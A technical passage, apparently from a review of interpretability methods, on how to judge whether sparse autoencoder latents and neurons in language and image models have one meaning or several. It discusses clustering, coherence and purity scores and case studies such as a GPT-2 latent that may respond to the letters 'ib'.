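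An investigator can test this by running the larger SAE on the contexts in each cluster and seeing which of its latents fire. The investigator has to look for latents that cover part of what the original latent covered, because different clusters can activate different latents even when the original has only one meaning. Dozens of latents are active on each token, so the larger SAE will probably have a football latent active in the football cluster even if the original latent responds only to corrected figures. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026), which studies latents for the first letters of words, offers a suitable rule. It counts a latent in a wider SAE as a fragment if at least half of the tokens that activate it lie in the region that the smaller SAE assigns to the letter. A general football latent would fail the equivalent test for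 corrected figures, because most of its tokens contain no correction.

The same study compares SAEs at equal sparsity and warns that whether an SAE looks polysemantic depends on how many latents are active at once. If the larger SAE also has a different sparsity, a split could come from the change in size or the change in sparsity.

If two clusters do go to separate fragments, the original latent may have mixed unrelated meanings, such as cheeses and printer errors, or it may have represented one broad concept, such as musical instruments, that divides into strings and drums. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) suggests a way to distinguish these cases. It assumes that a model builds its representations from a fixed set of basic features, and predicts that larger SAEs recover more of these features, starting with the most common. If a broad concept and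 its narrower parts are all basic features, a large enough SAE should contain latents for the concept and for its parts. A parent latent can disappear when it first splits and return in a still larger dictionary.

Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two models that turn whole texts into embeddings. In SAEs with roughly 4,000 latents, about 70% of the latents had matches in every larger size. SAEs of the two largest sizes recovered every level best in three hierarchies (prefixes, geography and species). Some parents disappeared and then returned as SAE size increased.

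If the theory is right, an accidental mixture, such as a latent for both cheeses and printer errors, should be absent from the largest SAEs, whereas a latent for a broad concept, such as all musical instruments, should persist or come back as the dictionary grows. Checking only one larger SAE could give the wrong answer, because the broad latent might be missing at just that size. No one has tested the theory this way on individual latents with several clusters, and results for embeddings of whole texts may not carry over to activations at single tokens.

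A latent that doesn't split can still have two senses, because the incentive to merge that Mencattini and colleagues described remains in a larger dictionary. The theory also requires that any two features sometimes occur separately, unless one is a more specific case of the other.

### Causes of a false split

Most false splits have one of four causes, and each calls for a different check.

| Cause | Typical clusters | Check |
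|---|---|---|
| Shared tokens or spelling | Unrelated subjects whose key words contain the same letters | Put the string into a new topic, then replace it with a synonym |
| Variety of topics | One cluster per subject, all with the same construction | Keep the construction and change the subject |
| Document format | Recipes, forum posts and code, or one cluster per source | Rewrite the same passage in another format |
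| A dense latent that tracks something other than topic | Broad clusters that cover much of the corpus | Measure how often the latent fires, then test for position and grammar |

Dense latents, which Sun and colleagues define as those active on more than 10% of tokens, need extra care. Such a latent fires more than 51 times on average in a 512-token excerpt, so nearly every document can supply an activating context. Clustering these contexts by topic therefore mostly shows which topics are in the corpus.

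Many dense latents respond to properties that a topic label would not describe. In SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Sun and colleagues found latents that track the distance from the start of a sentence, a paragraph or the whole input. They counted a latent as tracking position if the rank correlation between position and the activation vector's component along the latent's direction had an absolute value above 0.4. Other dense latents separate nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from grammatical words such as "the" and "in". Some are related to the model's uncertainty about the next token, and some in the final layer promote or suppress next tokens that begin with a given letter.

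The same dictionary can contain broad and narrow versions of a concept. Among the letter latents, one for next tokens beginning with "c" is active on 14% of tokens, while one for next tokens beginning with "cu" is active on 0.6%.

The hardest cases for clustering are dense latents that seem to take on a different meaning in each text. Sun and colleagues found pairs of latents with nearly opposite directions that divide a text between its main ideas. In one text, a pair seemed to separate facts about casinos from a search for a buyer. In another, the same pair separated healthcare from a press conference. Clustering could produce a coherent group for each of these topics, but the number of groups would keep growing as more texts were added.

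To test this, Sun and colleagues pushed the model's activations towards one latent of a pair and asked a language model judge which latent's examples the continuation resembled. For the 11 pairs where this most often changed the judge's answer in the intended direction, the judge called 2% to 5% of cases unclear when the examples came from the same text, and 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. Sun and colleagues suggest that these latents may work like registers, which hold whatever topic is current, though they can't rule out that the latents represent a general property that is hard to put into words. If the latents do work like registers, a new text written from the label "casino facts" might activate either one in the pair, so the fresh-text test should give inconsistent results.

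Sun and colleagues explain fewer than half of the dense latents they found, and they suspect that some are noisy combinations of several sparse features. The clusters of those latents could correspond to real senses, so high density is not a reason to dismiss every cluster.

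## Checking the result with measures that need no clusters

The checks in the previous sections start from clusters, so errors in the clustering affect them too. Some measures avoid this by giving each latent a single score for how similar its activating inputs are, without grouping them. The score can't show how many senses a latent has or what they are, but it doesn't require choosing a number of clusters, and an investigator can compute it for a whole dictionary. The investigator can then use it to check a clustering or to help decide which latents to cluster.

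### Similarity between pairs of inputs

Pach and colleagues introduced the Monosemanticity Score in 2025 for image models. It embeds the inputs with a separate pretrained encoder and takes a weighted mean of the cosine similarity over all pairs, in which strongly activating inputs count for more. If $a_n$ is the latent's activation on input $n$ and $e_n$ is that input's embedding, one can write a mean of this kind as

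$$\mathrm{MS}=\frac{\sum_{n<m}a_n a_m\cos(e_n,e_m)}{\sum_{n<m}a_n a_m}.$$

Suppose three images activate a latent with strengths 4, 4 and 1. The two strong ones have a similarity of 0.9, and the weak one has a similarity of 0.3 to each of them. The plain average of the three similarities is 0.50, but the weighted average is 0.70.

*Beyond the Hard Budget* (Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini, 2026) used the score to compare SAEs with 8,192 latents on the embeddings of three image models. Each SAE kept only the 32, 64 or 128 largest activations per image. On the ImageNet-1K photo collection, the average score fell as more latents were active, from 0.498 to 0.424 for CLIP and from 0.346 to 0.155 for a vision transformer (ViT) trained on labelled images. Penalizing the activations that the SAE computes and then discards raised the ViT's score with 32 active latents to 0.474 without reducing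 reconstruction quality.

The score also depends on the encoder. In *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, Filus and Pokuciński (2026) scored SAEs with three encoders. CLIP consistently gave the highest scores, followed by BLIP2 and then DINOv3. The average cosine similarity between images in general follows the same order, at 0.52 for CLIP, 0.33 for BLIP2 and 0.07 for DINOv3. A score of 0.5 could therefore indicate a coherent latent with one encoder and no coherence with another. Anyone who reports the score should also give the average for random pairs.

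### Measures that use labels

Jacquier and colleagues checked their results with class purity, which uses the class label of each ImageNet photo instead of an embedding. For each latent, they find the class $c^*$ that most often activates it. Binary purity is the share of the latent's activating images that belong to this class, and weighted purity is the share of its total activation:

$$\text{weighted purity}=\frac{\sum_{n:\,y_n=c^*}a_n}{\sum_n a_n},$$

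where $y_n$ is the class of image $n$. With 32 active latents, the ViT's SAE had an average binary purity of 0.244 and a weighted purity of 0.417, so its latents' strongest activations were more consistent than their weak ones. The penalty on discarded activations raised these to 0.384 and 0.553, in line with the Monosemanticity Score.

But the two measures differ on which model has the cleaner latents. At the same sparsity, the SAE for a third model, SigLIP2, had a much higher Monosemanticity Score than the ViT's (0.586 against 0.346) but a lower weighted purity (0.358 against 0.417). The ViT's training on labelled images may raise its purity, and encoder geometry may affect the Monosemanticity Score. Purity also depends on how fine-grained the labels are. A latent that fires equally on ten breeds of dog, each with its own class, has a purity of 0.1 even though "dogs" describes it perfectly.

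The separability score that Fereidouni and colleagues propose in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* applies a similar idea to text. It compares the distributions of a latent's activations on $k$ labelled concepts, such as parts of speech or news categories:

$$D=\sqrt{\frac{H(M)-\frac1k\sum_i H(f_i)}{\log_2 k}}.$$

Here $f_i$ is the distribution of activations on concept $i$, $M$ is the average of these distributions, and $H$ is entropy. The average score on DBpedia, a set of encyclopedia texts in 14 categories, was 0.405 for one layer of Gemma-2-2B, 0.621 for an SAE with about 16,000 latents, and 0.680 for one with about 65,000.

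Separable activations don't guarantee a single meaning. With four concepts, a latent that fires equally on two and never on the others scores 0.71. The same formula gives 0.64 to a latent that fires on only one concept, but a special rule raises this to 1. The rule also gives a 1 to a latent that fires on only one text in the dataset. SAE latents fire rarely, so this may account for some of the SAEs' advantage.

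### Comparing inputs by their other latents

Filus and Pokuciński avoid both labels and a separate encoder. Their Tversky Monosemanticity Score represents each input by the set of latents active on it, counting a latent as active if it exceeds its mean activation in the training data. For inputs with sets $A$ and $B$, the similarity is

$$T=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cap B|+\alpha\,|A\setminus B|+\beta\,|B\setminus A|}.$$

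The formula comes from the psychologist Amos Tversky's theory that people judge similarity by shared and distinctive features. With $\alpha=\beta=1$, the setting in the study, it is the number of latents active on both inputs divided by the number active on at least one. Suppose a latent for wings fires on images of two birds and an aeroplane. The first bird also activates latents for beaks, feathers and sky, the second activates beaks, feathers and branches, and the aeroplane activates windows, runways and sky. Counting the wings latent, the two birds share three of five latents, for a similarity of 0.6, while the first bird and the aeroplane share two of six, or 0.33. A latent's score is the average similarity over up to 1,000 random pairs of the inputs that activate it.

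The study trained 18 SAEs for each of the three image models on Mini-ImageNet, a set of photos in 100 classes. Across latents, the rank correlation between the Tversky score and the Monosemanticity Score ranged from 0.50 to 0.93 for DINOv3, from 0.62 to 0.82 for BLIP2, and from 0.22 to 0.90 for CLIP. One DINOv3 latent fired on a mixture of animals, textures, boats and food. Its Tversky score was only 0.05, but its Monosemanticity Score was about 0.3, higher than that of a latent with a less varied set of images.

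Filus and Pokuciński also tested whether SAEs with higher average scores allow more precise edits. They trained a classifier on the latents, deleted the ones most useful for recognizing a class, and measured how much accuracy on that class fell. With four latents deleted, the drop for CLIP correlated at 0.86 with the Tversky score and 0.65 with the Monosemanticity Score. For BLIP2, the Monosemanticity Score had the stronger correlation, at 0.75 compared with 0.62.

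Some of this may come from how the similarity is calculated. Both sets always contain the latent under study, so if every input has $k$ active latents and two inputs share only that one, their similarity is $1/(2k-1)$, which is 0.053 for $k=10$ and 0.008 for $k=64$. This gives SAEs with few active latents an advantage, and in the study they also tended to lose more accuracy after the first few deletions. Leaving the latent under study out of both sets would remove the advantage.

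Jacquier and colleagues tested only on images, as did Filus and Pokuciński. On text, both coherence scores would have the same weakness as sentence embeddings, because they would respond to a context's subject as well as its sense. The latent that fires on corrected figures would therefore probably score low.

### Why an average misses a rare sense

Suppose contexts with the same sense have a similarity of 0.8 and contexts with different senses have a similarity of 0.1. If a share $p$ of the contexts belongs to a second sense, about $2p(1-p)$ of the pairs are mixed, and the average similarity is

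$$0.8-0.7\times 2p(1-p).$$

The last column of the table shows the result when each pair is weighted by the product of its activations and the second sense activates the latent half as strongly as the first.

| Share of the second sense | Plain average | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2% | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| 5% | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| 50% | 0.45 | 0.49 |

A second sense with a 2% share lowers the weighted average by about 0.01, far too little to notice among the ordinary differences between latents. Foote describes a neuron whose main behaviour is almost 50 times as common as another, and it would look monosemantic by this measure.

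It helps to compute each context's average similarity to the others and inspect the lowest values. If 2% of 1,000 contexts are rare, each of those 20 has an average similarity of 0.11, while the rest have 0.79. The gap is visible without clustering, but someone still has to read the 20 contexts to find out whether they share a distinct meaning or are merely odd.

If the average is high but the algorithm returned five clusters of similar size, the clusters are probably slices of one group. A low average with several tight clusters could mean that the latent has several common senses, or that the algorithm split one sense by subject. When the average is low and there are no clear clusters, the latent may respond to a continuous range or to nothing in particular, or the representation may leave out whatever activates it. Agreement between a score and a clustering is stronger evidence if they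 use different representations, because a score based on the embedding that produced the clusters relies on the same evidence.

### Training against polysemanticity

Foote proposes measuring polysemanticity by the mean or maximum cosine distance between a latent's weight-filtered embeddings (activation vectors multiplied entry by entry by the latent's input weights). A rare sense raises the maximum however small its share of the contexts, but so does a single odd context.

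Foote also turned the distance into a training penalty. During training, each latent keeps a running average $\bar h$ of the activation vectors that have activated it, made up of 90% of the old average and 10% of the newest vector. For every input in a batch and every latent active on it, the penalty adds

$$1-\cos\big(w\odot\bar h,\;w\odot h\big),$$

where $h$ is the current activation vector and $w$ is the latent's input weights. A latent that responds to very different things should keep moving away from its own average and incur a high penalty.

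Foote tested the penalty on SAEs for the toy network mentioned earlier, which reads handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Foote switched the penalty on about 40% of the way through a single pass over the training data.

| Measure | Standard SAE | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| Latents active per image | 2.4% | 9.1% |
| Loss of digit accuracy, in percentage points | 1.5 | 4.6 |
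| Mean distance within a latent | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| Maximum distance within a latent | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| Test images that activate a latent | 7 | 32 |
| Latents that never fire | 23.8% | 3.7% |

The distances fell, but the SAE reconstructed its inputs less accurately and used almost four times as many latents per image. Foote suggests that latents came to represent single, broader features, such as lines and curves across the middle of the image, and tentatively judges these latents easier to interpret.

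The lower distances are weak evidence for this, because training minimized nearly the same quantity. The penalty can also fall without the latent becoming cleaner. If the latent's weights are zero for all but one neuron, all the distances are zero, as in the earlier example with rotated axes. The latent then copies that neuron, including any mixture of meanings the neuron has. The published results don't rule this out. A fairer test would score the latents with a measure not used in training, such as purity with respect to simple strokes and shapes.

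### Conditions that a valid measure must meet

Mencattini and colleagues use their tradeoff theorem to derive a requirement for measures of polysemanticity. When SAEs are allowed more active latents or more error, the lowest polysemanticity that any of them can reach must fall or stay the same. They turn this requirement into two tests on a collection of trained SAEs.

The first test uses every pair of SAEs in which one has no more active latents and no more error than the other, and is strictly lower on at least one. The violation rate $V$ is the share of these pairs in which the SAE with the tighter budget gets the lower polysemanticity score. $V$ should be 0 for a faithful measure and would be 0.5 for a random one. The second test ranks the SAEs by budget and computes a rank correlation $\rho$, which should be close to +1 if polysemanticity falls steadily as the budgets grow.

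They applied both tests to nine measures from SAEBench, a public benchmark for SAEs. The table shows four of them.

| Measure | What it tests | V, TopK | ρ, TopK | V, ReLU | ρ, ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse Probing | whether a few latents suffice to detect a known concept | 0.351 | +0.19 | 0.709 | −0.30 |
| Splitting | whether several latents divide one concept | 0.441 | +0.21 | 0.411 | −0.11 |
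| Absorption | whether narrow latents take over cases from a general one | 0.480 | +0.18 | 0.766 | −0.23 |
| AutoInterp | whether a language model can predict firing from a label | 0.886 | −0.68 | 0.993 | −0.63 |

For the TopK SAEs, the first three measures do slightly better than chance on both tests. The paper lists only Sparse Probing and Splitting as passing, but by its numbers Absorption passes too. No measure passes both tests for the ReLU SAEs. These results are for Gemma. According to its introduction, the paper also evaluates GPT-2 SAEs, but it reports no results for them.

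AutoInterp's poor result is striking because the label-scoring methods in earlier sections work in much the same way, but the tests are less decisive than they look. The theorem concerns the cleanest SAE possible within a budget. A trained SAE may be far from it, so a better training method could reduce error and make the latents cleaner without contradicting the theorem. In Jacquier and colleagues' experiments on ImageNet with 32 active latents, a penalty that concentrates activation in fewer latents raised the ViT SAE's explained variance from 0.776 to 0.800 and its Monosemanticity Score from 0.346 to 0.414. The first test would count the cleaner score as a violation because the new SAE has less error with the same number of active latents.

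Passing the tests doesn't validate a measure either, as Mencattini and colleagues acknowledge. For example, one divided by the number of active latents would always pass the first test, but it contains no information about meaning. They didn't audit any of the scores based on pairs of inputs.

### DAME and the most dominant latents

The measures so far usually end in an average that counts every latent equally, although some latents carry far more of the activation than others. Zhang and Wang define the dominance of latent $i$ on an input $x$ as its share of the total activation,

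$$\rho_i(x)=\frac{|f_i(x)|}{\sum_j |f_j(x)|},$$

and average this over inputs. In the SAEs they studied, which had thousands of latents each, the ten that fired most often typically carried 7.8% of the activation on an input. In some SAEs they carried more than 30%.

Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation (DAME) sorts latents into quarters by dominance and samples 20 from each. For each latent, a language model writes a label of at most 15 words from the 20 most strongly activating passages. The same model then receives the label and three other passages, one each from a high, a middle and a low activation group, and ranks the passages by activation strength. The score is the share of 20 such rankings that are completely correct.

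This design addresses the problem with the imagined latent for Socrates and Los Angeles, which fires on about one token in 10,000 and so may never fire in a random test set. DAME picks its passages by activation strength, so the test always includes strong firings. It also tests how strongly a latent fires, not just whether it fires. Zhang and Wang gave each of 80 synthetic latents two labels, one correct and one that swapped high and middle activation. DAME ranked the correct label higher for all 80, while scoring based only on whether the latent fires did so for at most 22.

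DAME would probably never evaluate the Socrates latent, because it skips latents that fire in fewer than 80 passages. The usual search covers 1,600 passages of 16 tokens, or 25,600 tokens, and the Socrates latent would fire two or three times in that many. A more common latent with a weak second sense could still get a good score. If Socrates activates it strongly and Los Angeles only weakly, a model given only the Socrates label will correctly rank the Los Angeles passage last.

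The most dominant quarter of latents scored about two percentage points lower than the rest. This gap appeared in 65% of the SAEs and was largest for the BatchTopK type, where the most dominant quarter scored 61.5% and the least dominant quarter scored 69.9%. Two of the seven types, Gated and JumpReLU, showed no significant gap. On average, the gap persisted when Zhang and Wang compared latents that fire equally often, so frequency alone doesn't explain it. They also trained 210 SAEs on synthetic data with known concepts, which removes the need for a language model judge. In those SAEs too, the dominant latents were less likely to fire within a single concept.

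An investigator who can't examine a whole dictionary should therefore rank its latents by average dominance on the relevant kind of text and start at the top, because a wrong label on a dominant latent distorts the explanation of many more inputs. A gap of two points is a weaker reason for this order, since it is too small to predict which latents have several senses. Many of these latents will also be dense, so they need the tests for position and grammar before anyone clusters their contexts by topic.

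Another useful check is whether a dominant latent has near-duplicates. Zhang and Wang count two latents as redundant if their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In the median SAE, latents in the most dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many redundant partners as the average active latent. In one SAE, a latent that fires on "the" and another that fires on possessives such as "whose" had a similarity of 0.74. One fired on 316 tokens and the other on 57, with only 7 in common, but adding either direction to the model's activations had nearly the same effect on its next-word predictions. The contexts of either latent alone would form a clean group and would not reveal the other latent, so an investigator who finds such a pair should read both sets of contexts before labeling either one.

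## Cases where clustering exposed or invented a second meaning

Few studies publish enough detail about a single unit for a reader to judge whether its second meaning is real. Kopf and colleagues publish this much for four units, to show that clusters with different average activations can all have accurate labels. For each unit, they give three of PRISM's five labels (shortened here) and each label's score on ten new texts.

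| Unit | Label | Mean activation | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, layer 47, neuron 3815 | Quantities, numbers and time periods | 0.46 | 0.99 |
| | Personal experiences or opinions | 0.42 | 0.98 |
| | Indefinite articles before certain nouns | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, layer 30, neuron 6472 | End-of-sequence tokens after descriptions of services, products or courses | 0.35 | 0.99 |
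| | Locations, events or entities and their details | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| | Possessives or the start of numbered lists | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| GPT-2 small, layer 10, latent 4369 | Financial institutions, people's names and medical scans | 3.08 | 0.58 |
| | A person's name containing "ib" | 4.55 | 0.89 |
| | IBM and cystic fibrosis | 2.95 | 0.99 |
| Gemma Scope, layer 0, latent 12182 | Products and their specifications | 1.33 | 0.84 |
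| | Home improvements, dental procedures, taxes and savings accounts | 1.56 | 1.0 |
| | Brexit negotiations or deals | 2.00 | 0.69 |

Most latents in the study did much worse. In the published version, Kopf and colleagues report how often the new texts activate a unit more, on average, than the control texts do. At least one of the five labels passed this weak test for 55 of 60 neurons in GPT-2 XL, but for only 17 of 59 latents in GPT-2 small and 23 of 60 in Gemma Scope. The single labels on Neuronpedia passed for 38 of the 60 Gemma Scope latents, even though PRISM had five attempts at each. The test has weaknesses with sparse latents, as described earlier, but these results are no evidence that dividing the contexts improved the labels for Gemma Scope.

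### A neuron that may respond to the word "a"

In 2023, OpenAI researchers listed neuron 3815 as "possibly monosemantic". Kopf and colleagues use it as their opening example of a neuron with many meanings. The scores seem to support them, since all three labels have an AUC of at least 0.98.

However, a single trigger could explain all three scores. One label is about indefinite articles, but texts about quantities and time periods are also full of phrases such as "a dozen", "a week" and "a few", and descriptions of personal experiences contain phrases such as "a wonderful meal at a little restaurant". If the neuron responds to "a" and "an", or more broadly to words that state how many, new texts written for any of these labels would activate it. The prompt's ban on listing the bracketed words makes this easy to miss, because a model given many examples with "a" in brackets may describe the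 texts' topics instead. The cluster labelled as articles has the highest mean activation, which fits this reading but doesn't prove it.

The label about personal experiences is also weak evidence because PRISM wrote several like it for other GPT-2 XL neurons, including "Personal updates" and one about first-person accounts. The control texts are machine-written, so a neuron that responds to any feature of chatty web prose could separate the two sets. Labels borrowed from other neurons scored close to chance on average, but if they reach 0.9 on this neuron, the three high scores mean very little.

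A third possibility is that the neuron's contexts look varied but share the kind of word the model expects next, such as a noun for an event or a period of time. The neuron's position makes this plausible, because layer 47 is the last layer of GPT-2 XL and a neuron there can affect only the prediction of the next token.

A quick check of the first reading would compare the neuron's activation on "She told me a story" and "She told me the story", then test first-person sentences without any articles or numbers. If the neuron stays strongly active on those first-person sentences, there is good reason to treat personal experience as a separate sense. So far, PRISM has found three descriptions that predict the neuron's activation, but this doesn't show that the neuron has three meanings.

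### A cluster that padding may have created

The first label for neuron 6472 may be an artifact of padding. PRISM pads short excerpts to 512 tokens, and many programs pad with the end-of-sequence token when a model has no separate padding token. If PRISM did this and included the padding in the average, a neuron that responds to this token would have a high average on any short text. Descriptions of services, products and courses are often short, so they would form a cluster with this label.

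Padding could also raise the scores of the other two labels. If the texts that Gemini wrote were often shorter than 512 tokens and the control texts were not, Gemini's texts would contain more padding and activate the neuron more, whatever they were about. An investigator can check this by leaving the padding out of the averages and scoring the labels again. If the scores then fall to chance, the clusters reflect the length of the texts more than any meaning the neuron detects.

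### Two neurons in GPT-2 small

Foote shows a neuron in layer 7 of GPT-2 small whose examples form six clusters, including the two neighbouring ones about numbers of events. These clusters are less likely than PRISM's to reflect only the subject of the texts, because they come from weight-filtered embeddings rather than embeddings of whole excerpts. They also don't seem to correspond to single words, since they group different wordings of the same idea.

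The count of six is less certain because it depends on cutting the tree at a distance of 0.5. A higher cut would probably merge the two clusters about events before most of the others, and a label such as "numbers of events" may cover both. Foote's online viewer marks the tokens that mattered for the neuron's activation, so a reader can check whether similar words activate it in both clusters. Testing the neuron on new sentences that count something other than events would show whether even the merged label is too narrow.

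The second neuron, whose main use outnumbers a rare one by almost 50 to 1, is the best illustration of why clustering is worth doing, but that ratio is based on very few examples. Foote used at most 100 examples per neuron, so the rare use appeared only once or twice. If it appeared twice in 100 examples, it could make up anything from about 0.2% to 7% of the texts above the activation threshold, so the true ratio might be as low as 13 to 1 or higher than 400 to 1.

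Someone who read 20 of the 100 examples at random would miss both rare ones 64% of the time, and would then probably conclude that the neuron has one meaning. A dendrogram puts the two rare examples on a separate branch, where they are hard to miss. Both passed the 75% activation threshold, so they are not just faint noise. But they could come from copies of one page, or be unusual for different reasons. Testing the neuron on a dozen new texts that imitate the rare use would be enough to find out whether it responds to that use reliably.

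### Units that people also judged

Latent 30319, from layer 5 of GPT-2 small, may have several meanings. Kopf and colleagues give it a label similarity score of 0.30, and the study's seven participants rated its clusters at 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. The participants rated two Gemma Scope latents, 10531 and 603, higher, at 0.90 and 0.80.

The study also measured how similar the participants' own labels were, using PRISM's embedding model, and got 0.79 for latent 10531 and 0.75 for latent 603. This helps to answer the objection to PRISM's scores that Gemini may have written five similar labels out of habit, because people who wrote their labels independently also found the clusters alike. Nobody reported whether the participants' labels predict when these two latents fire, so the theme they settled on may still be too vague.

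Latent 30319 may have received low ratings because it fires under several distinct conditions, or because its clusters contain unrelated web pages with no visible reason for the firing. People would rate the clusters as dissimilar in either case. The second explanation is a serious possibility, since PRISM found no label that passed the weak test for 42 of the 59 latents in GPT-2 small. Scoring each of the five labels separately would help distinguish the two explanations, because two labels that both predict firing and describe unrelated things would be much stronger evidence of distinct conditions than a low average similarity.

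A co-author and Gemini independently named special occasions and US presidents among the clusters of the GPT-2 XL neuron that received low scores from both people and PRISM. Their agreement suggests that these two clusters at least have recognizable subjects, which makes them reasonable candidates for further testing. The clusters on which they disagreed may be groups of leftover contexts. Kopf and colleagues suggest that the neuron picks up many topics that are rare in most collections of text.

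The method split the Gemma Scope latent for time into several clusters, even though the latent has one meaning. Almost all of Gemini's labels mentioned units of time, and the co-author called the same clusters "time measurements". For the remaining cluster, both described times of day and durations instead. The split did no harm here, because anyone who reads the labels can see that they describe the same thing.

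### The latent for "ib", IBM and cystic fibrosis

Clustering may have split a single meaning in latent 4369 of GPT-2 small. The latent may respond to the letters "ib" wherever they occur, since one of its labels is for names containing "ib" and the letters also occur in "IBM" and "fibrosis". It looks polysemantic from its labels because a person's name, a computer company and a lung disease are unrelated. This interpretation rests only on the published labels, and no one, including Kopf and colleagues, appears to have tested it.

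The label makes the connection harder to see because it uses the company's full name, International Business Machines, in which the letters "ib" never appear together. The texts probably contained "IBM", and Gemini may have spelled the name out because the prompt banned quotations.

The match could be a coincidence, since you can always find some pattern in a short list of words. But the letters come from one label and the match from another, which makes it more convincing. Even if one name in 20 contained "ib", two unrelated names would both contain it only once in 400 tries. A longer list of labels for GPT-2 small latents provides a further hint. Kopf and colleagues don't say which latent each label describes, but the list includes both the IBM label and one for the substring "ib" or "ibr", often in people's names. "Ibr" is in "fibrosis" as well as in names such as Ibrahim. If the substring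 label is one of the two labels for latent 4369 that the table leaves out, Gemini identified the common trigger in one cluster and missed it in another.

The label about financial institutions, names and medical scans could fit too. For example, the bank CIBC and the liver scan FibroScan both contain the letters. This is only a guess about what the excerpts contained, so it is weak evidence.

#### Why the scores don't settle it

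Both readings predict the AUC of 0.99 for the IBM and cystic fibrosis label, so it is not strong support for a separate sense. A text about IBM and cystic fibrosis will repeat those words, and therefore the letters, many times. A text about someone called Habib may use the name once and then switch to "he", which could explain why the label that names the letters scores lower, at 0.89. The difference is also small for a test with ten texts.

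The score of 0.58 is harder to interpret. If the latent is inactive on nearly all control texts, the score means that about six of the ten new texts activated it, because PRISM gives no credit for ties. If the latent often fires on control texts, 0.58 is close to chance and the label is probably wrong. Distinguishing these cases would require the number of texts with any activation as well as the AUC.

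The split probably comes from PRISM's sentence embedding, which would place an article about a footballer far from one about a lung disease even if the latent fires on the same two letters in both. K-means has only five clusters for perhaps dozens of subjects, so it has to put some unrelated texts together, such as those about IBM and cystic fibrosis. One would therefore expect a mixed label if the latent's contexts came from all over the web and shared only a spelling.

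*PURE* describes a close parallel in an image model, where CLIP falsely separated toy windmills from dogs. Its method can also assign a new image to the neuron's group with the most similar pattern of contributions from lower neurons. A text version of that step could show whether names with "ib" and the word "fibrosis" activate latent 4369 by the same route.

#### An objection, and some comparisons

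One good objection to the letters reading is that GPT-2 receives tokens, not letters. A common word such as "IBM" may be a single token, while a rarer name may break into pieces, one of which is "ib". Upper-case "IB" and lower-case "ib" are also different tokens. For the latent to respond to all of these, the model must have learned something about how its tokens are spelled. This is plausible, since the latent that fires on "station", "static" and "Stanford" seems to depend on the same kind of knowledge, but it isn't guaranteed. The latent might respond to the token "ib" in names and in "fibrosis", and also respond separately to the company.

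Other dictionaries contain latents that resemble each reading. Neuronpedia lists latent 23766 in an SAE by Joseph Bloom for layer 2 of GPT-2 small, and one of its two labels is "instances of the substring "ib" in various contexts". This suggests that a latent for the letters is possible in GPT-2 small. Neuronpedia labels a latent in another dictionary "references to the company IBM". The next tokens that latent promotes most include "Watson", the name of an IBM computer system, and "Corporation". If latent 4369 promotes those words, that would favor the company reading, whereas promoting tokens that complete words after "ib" would favor the letters.

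A third latent, number 271 in Bloom's SAE for layer 10, shows that the confusion can arise without clustering. According to Neuronpedia, GPT-3.5 Turbo described it as names that share a sequence of letters, while GPT-4o mini described it as names of individuals, particularly people in sports or public affairs. Both labels might fit the examples, but only the second implies that the latent would activate on a footballer whose name lacks the letters.

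None of these latents is evidence about latent 4369. The most direct evidence would be a list of the tokens it fires on. Neuronpedia hosts what appears to be the same dictionary, with 32,000 latents for layer 10.

#### Sentences that would settle it

Six sentences would separate the two readings.

| Sentence | If the latent fires on "ib" | If names, IBM and the disease are separate senses |
|---|---|---|
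| Our neighbour Habib phoned. | fires | fires |
| She works for IBM. | fires | fires |
| She works for Big Blue, the computer company. | inactive | fires |
| He has cystic fibrosis. | fires | fires |
| He has mucoviscidosis, the lung disease. | inactive | fires |
| The ibex crossed the ridge. | fires | inactive |

Big Blue is a nickname for IBM, and mucoviscidosis is another name for cystic fibrosis. GPT-2 small is an old, small model and may not have learned either synonym, so a latent that stays inactive on those two sentences is only weak evidence that it responds to the letters. The last sentence is more informative because an ibex is not a person, company or disease. If the latent fires on it and on other unrelated words containing the same letters, the simplest label is "ib". The investigator should check how the tokenizer splits each word and include some words in which "ib" is a token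 and some in which it isn't.

Kopf and colleagues present the published example as evidence that sampling from a range of activations captures several meaningful patterns per unit. If the letters reading holds up, the patterns would still be real groups of texts, but the latent would respond to all of them for the same reason.

### Product descriptions and Brexit deals

The answer to the same question is less clear for latent 12182 in Gemma Scope. Its labels cover product specifications, a list that runs from home improvements to savings accounts, and Brexit negotiations. No label mentions a spelling or a particular word.

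A shared word is still a reasonable suspicion because the latent is in layer 0, the first layer of the model. Its input vector has been through only one round of attention, so the model has had little chance to combine words into a subject such as international negotiations. Latents this early often depend heavily on the current token. One candidate is "deal", which occurs in one of the labels and would be common in advertisements for products, home improvements and savings accounts. Another is "extension", which could refer to Brexit, houses or tax deadlines. This kind of guess is weak, since two such different words both fit. One of the labels for latent 4369 already included the letters, but here the only support for a word is that it seems to suit the labels.

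The scores are another reason to suspect that the labels name the subjects of the texts rather than what triggers the latent. The Brexit cluster has the highest mean activation of the three, at 2.00, but its label has the lowest AUC, at 0.69, which is barely above what a useless label could score by chance with ten texts. If Brexit itself activated the latent, almost every new text about Brexit should activate it. These texts may activate it only when they happen to include the right word.

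The list of home improvements, dental procedures, taxes and savings accounts has the opposite pattern. Its AUC is 1.0, which means all ten texts written from it activated the latent more than every control text did. A perfect score for four such different subjects suggests that they share something. It could be a word, or it could be a broad theme, since households plan and pay for all four. Product descriptions would fit that theme too, which would leave Brexit as the only candidate for a second sense.

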